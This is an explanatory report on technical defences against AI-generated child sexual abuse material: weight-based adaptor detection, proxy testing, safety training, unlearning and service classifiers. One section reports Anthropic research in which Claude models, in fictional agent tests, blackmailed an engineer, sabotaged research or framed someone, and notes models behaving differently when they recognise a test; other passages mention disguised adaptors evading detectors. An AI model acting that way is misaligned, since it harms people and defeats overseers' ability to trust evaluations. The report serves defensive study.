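Running thousands of adaptors through a large model takes time and expensive hardware. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a method that avoids running the model. An adaptor changes each affected layer by adding a matrix, ΔW = BA. The researchers used standard linear algebra to find the direction, u₁, in which that matrix pushes the layer's output most strongly. They then joined these directions across layers and trained simple classifiers on the result.

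The researchers used the apparent age of the people in the training images as a stand-in for illegal material. The classifier separated adaptors trained on faces of children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader set of seven subjects, including birds, scenes and textures, probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 against the classifier's 0.976. Combining the two methods raised the score to at least 0.993, so platforms and police may not have to choose between them.

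The researchers also disguised some adaptors to seem innocent in ordinary use. The overall score on age fell to 0.83, but it was still 0.96 for adaptors that had learned to depict children. Africa and colleagues mention two other ways of evading the method that worked moderately well, and they rightly withhold the details.

The age detector covers only half of Thorn's proxy test. It would probably also flag an illustrator's adaptor for drawing characters in a children's book, so distinguishing that from an abuse adaptor would require another signal. An adult-content detector is the obvious choice, but Africa and colleagues didn't test the two detectors together.

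#### Stopping before the picture forms

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, audit a fine-tuned diffusion model by comparing its behaviour with that of its base model during the late denoising steps. They chose these steps because the prompt has less influence there, so the tester doesn't need to find the right words. The method was over 90% accurate on 320 models the researchers trained and 690 they collected from Civitai, and it was 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods.

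All of those models depicted subjects such as celebrities, cartoon characters and video-game figures. Yuan and colleagues' method needs a few example images of whatever the auditor is looking for, and Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that an ordinary auditor could not legally hold such images of child abuse. A hotline can lawfully hold them, so it could perhaps run this kind of audit, but it would need legal advice on whether producing a partly finished image counts as generating abuse material.

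Thorn describes a related idea of connecting an image model's output directly to a CSAM classifier. The tester would type a prompt and see only a score, never an image. This may not solve the legal problem, because Suriyakumar and colleagues say that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the US even if the attempt fails. The classifier would also have to work well on AI-generated material, and Thorn gives no test results for the idea.

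#### Using text in place of images

Testers can also work with written descriptions of harmful images. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in TechTarget's *Vendors struggle to prevent GenAI use in child sexual abuse* that testers have to use either these descriptions or proxies. His team found that generative AI was good at describing violent imagery and useful for moderating it, but "not so great when it comes to explicit content". Thiel was speaking in 2024 and gave no error rates, so this is weak evidence about current models.

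Text grading is limited for image models because a written description can show that a system understood a request, but not whether it could have drawn the result. The method works better for products that both write and draw than for models that only draw.

#### Looking for the ability inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a network cause which behaviour. In principle they could find the parts that let a model combine children with sexual content, which Kale and colleagues suggest weakening. They describe using interpretability to audit for CSAM as unexplored. Most existing techniques identify a concept by generating images of it, and researchers who look for models trained on CSAM to check their results may face legal risk. Interpretability is the least mature of these approaches, but it is the only one that might explain why a model has the ability.

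#### Working through an organisation with legal authority

Some researchers work around the limits on data by partnering with a body that is permitted to hold it. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) describes a project to build a CSAM detector using material that experts at a Polish public agency, NASK-Dyżurnet, had collected and labelled. Under this arrangement, the only example images the researchers could publish were neutral pictures or adult pornography that the detector had wrongly flagged.

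This route is well established for classifiers, and Suriyakumar and colleagues used it to get their only results for child sexual abuse material itself. It is much less developed for testing what generative models can produce. In the US, only the police may run such tests. The UK's planned testing defence would let authorised organisations run them.

### Do results on a stand-in carry over?

Almost every method described so far depends on a model behaving similarly on a legal stand-in and on the real category. The evidence on this is thin, and some of it is discouraging.

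*Evaluation without Generation* offers the most direct evidence because it tested Gaussian probing on adult content and then on abuse adaptors, and the method worked on both. But the team trained the final classifier on real abuse adaptors, so the study shows that the method carries over, not that a classifier trained only on legal material would recognise the illegal kind. Most developers would need the second result because they can't get abuse adaptors to train on.

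The comparison between methods on adult content didn't carry over to the abuse adaptors. On the Civitai adaptors, before the researchers altered them, the raw-weight method looked as good as probing. On the abuse adaptors its AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.87, which the researchers attributed to having very few examples. A platform that chose the raw-weight method based on the adult-content results would have made a serious mistake.

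Africa and colleagues have only indirect evidence that their age detector would work on adaptors that combine child faces with sexual content. They trained it on adaptors that each covered a single age group, then applied it to 270 adaptors trained on mixtures of adult and child faces. The detector's confidence that an adaptor was a child one rose with the share of child faces, passing the halfway mark when that share was about 55%. This shows that the detector can handle cases between adult and child. Sexual content varies separately from age, however, and the researchers say their results don't guarantee success on adaptors that combine the two.

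The evidence is even weaker for base models. Creţu and colleagues used glasses as a stand-in, but nobody has checked whether models learn glasses the way they learn nudity.

Stand-ins can also cause harm. To test whether someone could fine-tune a filtered model to depict a particular child, Creţu and colleagues used public photographs from a celebrity child's social media profiles. They later questioned that choice and wrote that researchers should ideally get consent from the child and a parent. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledged that their adult datasets may have included intimate images that people never agreed to share, and promised to delete the datasets and the adult adaptors on publication.

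Lawful direct testing could help most by calibrating the proxy tests. Suppose an authorised tester ran Thorn's proxy test on 20 image models and then measured how often each one produced CSAM. If both measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, developers could use the proxy test with some confidence and would never have to make an illegal image themselves. If the rankings differed, developers would learn not to rely on a low proxy score. The tester would need to publish only the scores. It would have to repeat the exercise from time to time, because larger models may combine concepts more easily than the ones in the original sample.

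An authorised tester could also settle disputed flags. For example, it could check the adult adaptors that Gaussian probing labelled as abuse, to find out whether the method had raised false alarms or found material that the platform had missed.

### The debate over whether child safety needs new methods

Kale and colleagues argue that child safety needs new technical methods. They support this with a list of 15 open problems, including how to assess models for CSAM automatically, and respond to several opposing views.

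Kale and colleagues argue that the legal limits on CSAM create obstacles that in some cases require entirely new techniques. The most obvious objection is that developers already have the right tools and should use them more strictly, since careful control of datasets, content filters, adversarial testing and monitoring after release also matter for disinformation and extremism. Kale and colleagues agree that the problems overlap, but they point to differences between CSAM and other restricted material. Security clearance can give a researcher access to government secrets, but there is no clearance for CSAM. Privacy law protects medical records, but it doesn't stop anyone from testing what a model knows about medicine.

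This reply is convincing for image generation, but an audit in the same paper lends some support to the objection. The audit covered the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and CSAM. Only three of the 14, all from OpenAI, had any reported evaluation for explicit content, which is half of Thorn's proxy test and legal to measure. Five had no model card. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests that many developers could do more, or at least disclose more, without a new method.

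Others say that the problem can't be solved, that safety researchers should focus on existential risks, or that AI-generated CSAM is harmless or at least preferable to other CSAM. Kale and colleagues point to substantial evidence of harm and argue for investing in several areas of safety at once. They add that reports are rising sharply and that work now could reduce harm quickly. The claim about rising reports is weaker because it rests partly on the NCMEC count that Amazon's scans of training data inflated, but the argument about harm doesn't depend on that count.

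A third group of critics would put social and legal measures first. They favour teaching children and parents about online risks, supporting victims, updating criminal law, and making platforms liable for harmful products. They argue that too much attention to technical safeguards may create a "false sense of technological solvability" while the underlying causes go unaddressed. Some also say that existing methods would be enough if lawmakers removed the legal barriers to testing.

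Kale and colleagues answer that policy has to go together with technical progress and draw on it. They warn that even the vetted testing they recommend would need careful rules to prevent leaks and misuse. They don't say how much of their research agenda would still be necessary if direct testing became legal.

The best testing method probably depends on the type of model. A few dozen companies build the leading image generators, and an authorised organisation would learn more by testing each one directly than by using any proxy. But Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that Civitai users trained hundreds of thousands of adaptors in one month. No organisation could prompt each of those and review the results, and each successful test would leave it with another illegal image to secure. Even if the law fully protected testers, checking adaptors would still require methods that don't generate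 images.

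## Safeguards trained into the model

When a test exposes a weakness, the developer can fix the model itself by training it further. The change remains part of the model wherever it is used, including in other companies' apps, unlike a filter or a system prompt.

This kind of training is hardest when the right answer depends on who is asking. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why abused children so often tell nobody. A parent might ask to make it easier for their child to talk, a survivor to understand their own years of silence, and an offender to learn what keeps a child quiet. All three could type the same sentence, and the model can't check who typed it.

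A good answer would explain that children may stay silent about abuse because they feel ashamed, expect nobody to believe them, or care about their abuser. It would also describe what helps a child to speak and where to get help. A parent or survivor who asked would gain a lot from this, and an offender would learn little that isn't already in school leaflets. If the user then showed that they wanted to keep a particular child silent, the model should refuse.

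### Turning failures into examples

A test round leaves the developer with a collection of bad answers. Staff, or another model, write the answers that the model should have given, and the developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs of requests and answers. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

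L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the approved answer. The lower L is, the more likely the model is to write that answer to that request.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models on refusals that briefly explain the safety concern and, where appropriate, offer a safe alternative or general guidance.

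The developer also needs examples in which the model should answer. If it trained only on failures, every example about child abuse might end in a refusal, and the model could learn to avoid the subject, leaving parents and survivors without help. A better set would include a full answer to a question about why children stay silent, and a refusal in a similarly worded conversation where the user's harmful purpose has become clear. The closer the wording of the two, the less the model can rely on vocabulary to tell them apart.

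Developers rarely know how real offenders phrase their requests. Kale and colleagues point out that existing methods need either training prompts similar to those the model should refuse or sample prompts in the model's instructions. They add that prompts written by testers may not reflect what offenders do. A model trained on testers' prompts will be best prepared for the offenders testers can most easily imagine.

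### Written policies and the reasons behind them

Developers can also train a model on a written policy and the reasons for it. For the question about silence, the policy might allow general information, because parents, teachers and survivors need it, but forbid advice on keeping a child from speaking. The reasons matter because no policy can list every case. A model that has learned why general information is allowed has some basis for answering a school nurse whose question the policy doesn't cover.

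Anthropic uses a long document of this kind, called Claude's constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers turned it into training examples. They split the constitution into sections and had a Claude model write a difficult request related to each one. The model drafted an answer, reviewed it against the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better. The researchers then trained on the rewritten answers. In the case of the silent child, a first draft might list the reasons accurately, and the rewrite might add what a parent could do about each.

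Another approach trains the model on documents about the policy after the main training run but before the fine-tuning that teaches it to chat. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which policy documents they had been trained on. When developers repair a model, the same refusal examples could therefore lead to a narrow rule in one model and a broader one in another.

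### Rewards that count both kinds of mistake

Developers usually follow the examples with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader penalises only harmful answers, the model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the grader has to penalise needless refusals too.

The balance between the penalties decides what happens to the parent's question. Let p be the share of people asking who are offenders, H the penalty for helping an offender, and R the penalty for refusing someone with a legitimate reason. Answering costs pH on average and refusing costs (1 − p)R, so answering is better whenever

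p < R / (R + H).

If H is 100 and R is 1, the model should answer when fewer than about 1% of the people asking are offenders. If one in a thousand is an offender, the expected harm is 0.1 from answering and almost 1 from refusing. If the conversation continues until half of the people who would write such messages are offenders, the expected harm is 50 from answering and 0.5 from refusing. If R is zero, the model should never answer.

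The penalty H also depends on what the answer contains. General information that an offender could find in a school leaflet might carry a penalty of 5 instead of 100, and the model should then give it even if one in seven people asking is an offender. A well-designed reward therefore pushes the model towards a careful answer, an option missing from a simple choice between answering and refusing.

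These penalties are the developer's judgments, and the grader may apply them badly. Kutasov and colleagues found that selecting training examples with a preference model, which Anthropic uses to score answers during reinforcement learning, worked worse than selecting them with a language model told what to look for. They think the preference model was poor at judging behaviour in the situations they were studying. Similarly, a grader that treated every mention of child abuse as harmful would pass that mistake on to the model being trained.

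Graders can also miss over-refusal. Sam and colleagues sort answers to harmless requests into four groups: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. They count only the last two as over-refusal, so a reply that gave a survivor two vague sentences about how complicated silence is would count as compliant. For child safety, a developer would do better to count unhelpful answers separately.

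### Learning the test instead of the rule

Suppose testers find 40 conversations in which the model told an apparent offender too much, and the developer trains the model on corrected versions. The model now handles all 40 well, but it would do so whether it had learned to consider what the user wants, learned only those 40 phrasings, or learned to say little whenever a child and a secret appear together.

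The main weakness of repairing a model case by case is that it may learn to handle only cases like those it was trained on. A held-out test catches a model that has memorised particular prompts, but it can miss the same kinds of cases as the training set if the same people wrote both. If all the prompts are single questions in English, the held-out score doesn't measure how the model responds to a parent who asks in Portuguese or an offender who raises the subject after an hour of friendly conversation. Developers need tests that differ from the training examples in form as well as in wording.

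#### What Anthropic found when it trained on its own test

Kutasov and colleagues measured this weakness in a different area. They studied Claude's own misconduct and did not test child safety. In their tests, the model acts as an autonomous agent in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over three such tests:

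| Added training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Same kind of cases, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 0–1% |

Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in nearly the same situation as the test had little effect. Adding the reasons to the answers helped much more. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

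Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same problem. After Anthropic trained it on such cases, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training cases, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them.

The advice data did better than the largest set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through, so they look quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites its answer to follow the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

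In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. These documents also helped after the model had gone through reinforcement learning.

Parts of this may apply to child safety. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a single known way of getting past a model's refusals. A developer can list such cases and train on them. Answering the parent well is a broader problem. It resembles the advice data, since in both the model has to work out what would help the person and whom the answer might hurt. A developer could test fairly easily whether similar data improves child safety. It could train one copy of a model on child-safety failures and another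 on well-reasoned advice to parents, teachers and survivors, then compare the two on long conversations that were in neither training set.

There are reasons not to expect too much from this training. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, and Anthropic had been using their methods since Opus 4.5.

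#### When the model recognises a test

Fixed tests can also mislead because a model may notice that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that it turns the failures it finds into fixed tests and follows the results from one model to the next. Models that often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected them to behave better in tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores are useful for ranking models even where the measured rates are wrong.

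In child-safety tests, a model may easily recognise that a parent is invented if their story is tidy and has no spelling mistakes, and these signs could affect its response. Test cases based on real conversations avoid some of this problem, but developers have to protect the people in them.

### During the main training run or afterwards

So far, most of these repairs happen after pretraining, the main training run. Sam and colleagues cite growing evidence that safeguards added at that stage are shallow. They often affect only the first few tokens of an answer, and later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them. An education company that fine-tunes a chatbot on maths exercises could therefore unintentionally make it worse at answering a frightened pupil.

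Sam and colleagues tested the effect of including safety material in the main training run, and whether the timing matters. They trained small language models (1.7 billion parameters) on 600 billion tokens each. Some of the safety material was harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to keep the facts and explain the danger. For example, a forum post about keeping children quiet could become a passage on recognising and reporting pressure to stay quiet. The researchers turned the worst pages into requests paired with refusals. For some models, they also scattered a marker through harmful text so that the model learned to associate the marker with harm.

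One model trained on this material from the start. Others trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run before starting on this material, and one trained on only safe text throughout. All of them then went through the same instruction training, which included safety examples, so the model trained on only safe text was first taught to refuse at that stage.

| Safety material begins | Average on seven ability tests | Trivia questions answered | Safety results |
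|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | Safest when the harm marker steers the output |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | Among the safest in ordinary use |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | Among the safest in ordinary use, before further fine-tuning |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | Least safe before instruction training |

Introducing the safety material 20% of the way through training looks like the best choice for ordinary use, because models trained this way were among the safest before instruction training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on school maths problems. Introducing it from the beginning worked best with a method of generating text in which the model drafts several continuations at once and drops those where it predicts the harm marker will come next. The earlier a model had seen the safety material, the more cleanly a simple classifier could separate harmful from safe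 text using the model's internal activations, which may explain why this method worked.

Making the models safer did not reduce their ability much. Average scores hardly differ, and the models that got the safety material early answered about twice as many trivia questions as the safe-text model, perhaps because the rewritten pages contained facts that the safe-text model never saw. Models that got the material earlier also refused fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging for the parent and the survivor, since a developer might expect a model that has seen more refusals to refuse more often.

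O'Brien and colleagues, whose study came up earlier, successfully used text filtering against knowledge of biological threats, whereas the safe-text model did poorly. But O'Brien and colleagues measured what a model knows, while Sam and colleagues measured whether it goes along with a harmful request. Filtering is a good way to keep specialised knowledge out of a model. It does little for the question about silence, where the facts are harmless and the model has to judge how someone might use them. Sam and colleagues also cite research in which models that had never seen harmful text were more likely to comply with harmful requests, because they understood the requests less well.

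These models were very small by current standards, and larger ones may respond differently to timing. The tests covered general harms such as those in standard benchmarks. Sam and colleagues also changed only the starting point, so the models that began earlier saw more safety material, and both the timing and the amount could have contributed to the results.

#### Adding documents between the two stages

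Changing the main training run is expensive, and mistakes there are hard to undo. Researchers have therefore tried adding material between the main run and later training, a stage called midtraining. Li et al. and Kutasov et al. both report that this helps. OpenAI got a much weaker result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026.

OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs face a choice and behave well. A second copy got documents in which the AIs behave badly, and a third got none. All three then went through reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and coding, with no safety training, so that any differences would come from the documents.

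On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which could have helped it learn good behaviour later.

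The results conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues' documents covered Claude's own principles and character, whereas OpenAI's retold a narrow range of fictional situations. Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which would tend to preserve it. OpenAI's copies had no comparable training. A developer adding documents about child protection should therefore check whether they still help after all later training has finished.

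A developer's options for fixing a failure depend on when the developer finds it. If the main run has finished, only the later stages can help the current model, but the same failures can go into the main training data for its successor. OpenAI expects developers to prefer the intermediate stage to the main run because the intermediate stage is easier to try safely.

### Removing a concept from an image model

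Refusal training teaches a model not to use an ability but leaves the ability in place. That may be acceptable for knowledge the developer wants the model to have, such as why abused children stay silent. It is much less acceptable for an image model that can generate images of child abuse, and developers would prefer that such a model lack the ability. Two techniques aim to remove it, and people often confuse them.

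In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which stops certain content from appearing in its output. "Unlearning" can mean either, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

#### Suppressing a concept

Concept erasure mostly works by suppression. At each step, a diffusion model predicts which part of the noise to take away. It makes this prediction with the prompt and without it, and the difference pushes the picture towards what the prompt describes. To erase a concept c, such as a cartoon character, a developer can fine-tune the model so that its prediction for c becomes

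ε(x, ∅) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)].

Here x is the noisy picture, ε(x, ∅) is the prediction without a prompt, and η sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. The predictions come from an unchanged copy of the model. With η at zero, the model responds to the character's name as it would to an empty prompt.

Kale and colleagues note that such methods need only a written description of the concept to be erased. This is valuable for child safety because developers never have to handle an illegal image. They still have to check the result with proxy tests, unless the erased concept is legal, such as adult sexual content.

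Kale and colleagues report that adversarial prompts can also defeat these methods, and that the methods offer at best a probabilistic assurance that the knowledge has been removed. They change how the model responds to a description, but may leave much of the underlying ability intact. Users of an open-weight model can also change its parameters again.

#### Exact and approximate removal

Let D be the training data, F the files to forget, and A(D) the model produced by training on D. Training involves chance, so A(D) is one draw from a probability distribution over possible models. Removal is exact if the repaired model has the same distribution as A(D without F), a model trained without those files.

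Approximate removal only has to come close. Under one common definition, for any set M of possible models,

P(repaired model in M) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in M) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Setting both to zero gives exact removal. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all the methods with proofs of this kind are for models that sort things into categories, and that they don't carry over directly to models that generate images or text.

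Retraining from scratch without the files removes their influence completely, and developers can reduce the computation this requires by planning ahead. For example, if a system consists of ten models that each learned from a different tenth of the data, deleting one file means retraining only one model.

Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM requires exact removal because developers need a strict guarantee that abuse images have no effect on what the model produces. The argument is strongest from the point of view of the children in the pictures, because a survivor whose photographs were in the training data has good reason to want certainty that they are completely gone. Kale and colleagues also ask developers to consult survivors about partial cleaning, since survivors may see remaining traces as a further violation.

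Even exact removal would cover only the files that the developer identifies, and hotlines keep adding to their lists of known material. Developers could collect deletions and retrain periodically, as Bogen and colleagues mention for privacy requests, but the old model would stay in use until then. Retraining is harder to arrange if the person who finds the images didn't build the model and has to persuade the original developer.

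The larger problem is that a model can produce things that were not in its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every picture of Spider-Man and retrains, and whose new model might still draw something that looks like him. They say that removing CSAM from training data may be necessary but is not sufficient. Kale and colleagues' experiments with blonde hair and glasses also support this conclusion. Their stated goal is to erase the *concept* of CSAM, but exact removal needs a list of files, and no such list exists for a concept that the model can assemble from legal pictures. Exact removal can therefore assure a survivor that their images no longer influence the model, but the developer still needs some form of suppression to stop the model from combining children with sexual content.

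Newer research tries to make removal easier by organising the model differently from the start. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic researchers studied a way to confine knowledge with both good and harmful uses to particular modules of a language model, which a developer can switch on or off. Kale and colleagues describe a related design in which a model looks up sensitive data in a separate store that its developer can withdraw. If something similar worked for image models, a developer could keep adult sexual content in one module and leave it out of any version that draws children. The developer would still need to sort the training pictures correctly, and Kale and colleagues warn that classifiers for sexual imagery are unreliable. They also warn that separating the data this way may make ordinary pictures worse.

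Neither removal nor suppression can control how people use a model's answers. Bogen and colleagues make the broader point that the same generative AI output can serve good and bad purposes. A parent and an offender may read the same paragraph about why children stay silent, and no change to the model's parameters will make it useful only to the parent.

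## Detection, warnings and enforcement in a running service

A model responds to the text and images it is given, but the company that runs it as a service also knows which account sent a request and what the same person tried last week. The company can block the request, close the account or alert a hotline. None of this works on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### One request, from prompt to report

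Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a child to a chatbot that edits pictures, and asks for a sexualised version.

The service usually checks a message's text first. It can compare the text with lists of terms and web addresses linked to abuse, and run a classifier that scores the meaning of the whole message. OpenAI provides such scores free to developers who build on its models. Its developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, warns that the classifier's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so developers need a separate tool for images.

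According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company compared uploaded files with the hashes of known abuse material and ran Thorn's classifier to detect new material. These checks matter even for a product that produces only text, because OpenAI has seen users upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them, or include them in sexual role play.

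In this example, though, the photograph might be an ordinary school portrait. Hash matching would not flag it because nobody has catalogued it, and the classifier would not flag it because it isn't abusive. Only the text check and the model's trained refusal can stop the request at this point.

If both fail, the service can still score the new picture before the user sees it. OpenAI can score a model's text output and return the scores with it, but the model still generates the text as normal and the developer has to act on the scores. A further drawback of checking image output is that the image already exists by the time the check runs.

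Each layer also blocks some legitimate requests. OpenAI measured this on the image generator it built into GPT-4o. In automated attacks covering many kinds of harm, 3.1% of attempts still produced an unsafe result when the system blocked prompts and outputs. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut that to 2.5% but raised refusals of legitimate requests from about 10% to 17%. A company might accept that increase to prevent child abuse but not to prevent milder harms, so there is reason to tune the layers separately for each harm.

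At OpenAI, a trained employee reviews a conversation for possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban the person. If the company lets a pattern of abuse continue, OpenAI bans the company. In its guide for developers, OpenAI asks them to attach a stable, scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so that it can trace misuse to one person without cutting off the app's other users.

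Finally, the company reports the case to a hotline such as NCMEC. A useful report includes details such as the IP address and device, because NCMEC needs them to decide which police force should receive it. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, calling Amazon's reports from its training data "inactionable" because they lacked such details. The AI-related reports from other companies contained data she could pass to the police.

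### Why rare abuse is hard to detect

Suppose people upload 10 million images to a service and 100 of them show abuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 90 abusive images and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged images show abuse, even though the classifier judges 99.9% of all images correctly.

Let π be the share of images that are abusive, s the share of those that the classifier catches (its recall), and f the share of innocent images that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flag is right, called precision, is

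precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Precision depends heavily on π, which is a fact about the service's users and not about the classifier. The same classifier gives very different results on three services with 10 million images each:

| Share of images that are abusive | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
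| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

A vendor that tests its classifier on a collection where half the images are abusive will report higher precision than most customers will get, because abusive images are much rarer on most services.

False alarms do more harm in a running service than in cleaning training data. If each image came from a different account and the service banned every flagged account, it would ban about 10,000 innocent people to stop 90 offenders. Checking all the flags by hand at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours.

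A classifier usually gives each image a score, and the company flags images that score above a threshold it chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more abuse. The company could also act only when two classifiers both flag an image. If both were as good as the one above and their mistakes were unrelated, this would leave only about 10 false alarms but miss 19 abusive images instead of 10. In practice their mistakes would overlap, so more false alarms would remain.

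### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced an image classifier that vetted organisations can use for free. It is meant to find new abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and has a separate signal for whether an image may come from AI. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated on images uploaded by users that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that each flag was about twice as likely to be right. The second claim follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 0.52 times as many flags multiplies the share of correct flags by 1/0.52, or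 about 1.9.

In the example of 10 million images, the new classifier would cut the flags from about 10,090 to about 5,250, of which 90 would still be abusive. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.7%. The 48% figure would also fit a rise from 40% to 77%, but not an old precision above 52%, because the new precision would then exceed 100%.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. At fal, which runs AI image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is the classifier's precision at a strict setting, and it leaves out abuse that scored lower. At invideo AI, a video generation company, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's own rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, a content moderation firm, found that the classifier detected 90% of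 drawings and animations that sexualise children. This is recall, and without a false-alarm rate it gives little idea of how many innocent cartoons a reviewer would have to look at.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is a non-profit that builds free safety software and is OpenAI's launch partner for this tool. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

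The most troubling result is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, but caution that it holds for real abuse only if the test images resemble it, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Even so, a service that relied on this signal alone would probably protect Black children less well. It could partly compensate by sending lower-scoring images to human reviewers.

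### Should companies publish how well their classifiers work?

Seven months before OpenAI's release, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that nobody could say how well child-safety classifiers work. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Buyers have so little choice that sellers have little reason to publish test results, whereas developers in the rest of the AI industry publish them to win customers because hundreds of models compete.

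Their case for publication is practical. Some tools are trained on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, so they can miss a picture in which the child's face is hidden or nobody is naked. A safety engineer often can't find out which kind a vendor sells, so teams set thresholds badly, assign reviewers to the wrong material or give up on the tool.

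The main objection is that offenders could read the same document and learn which images are likely to get through. François and colleagues answer that security experts have long rejected relying on secrecy, because attackers find weaknesses anyway. They also say a service should have several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can defeat the whole system.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can often search software for flaws on a private copy, at no risk. An offender who wants to find out what a company's classifier misses has to upload abuse images to a service that may report them to the police, so secrecy does make the search more dangerous. But the contents of the document matter a great deal. The finding that a classifier misses more images of Black children is of little use to an offender, and a company can use it to fix the problem. A list of the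 specific changes to a picture that lower its score would help offenders avoid detection, and a company could share that privately with the organisations that use the tool.

Companies also worry about criticism and lawsuits, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The first company to publish is at a disadvantage, because admitting to missing 39% of some images looks worse than publishing nothing. A common test would remove much of this disadvantage. François and colleagues suggest that a body such as NCMEC or the IWF hold a fixed set of verified images on its own servers, run each developer's classifier on them and return only the scores. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests. ROOST has begun research into how accurate such tools are, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who also led the working group behind the 2024 principles.

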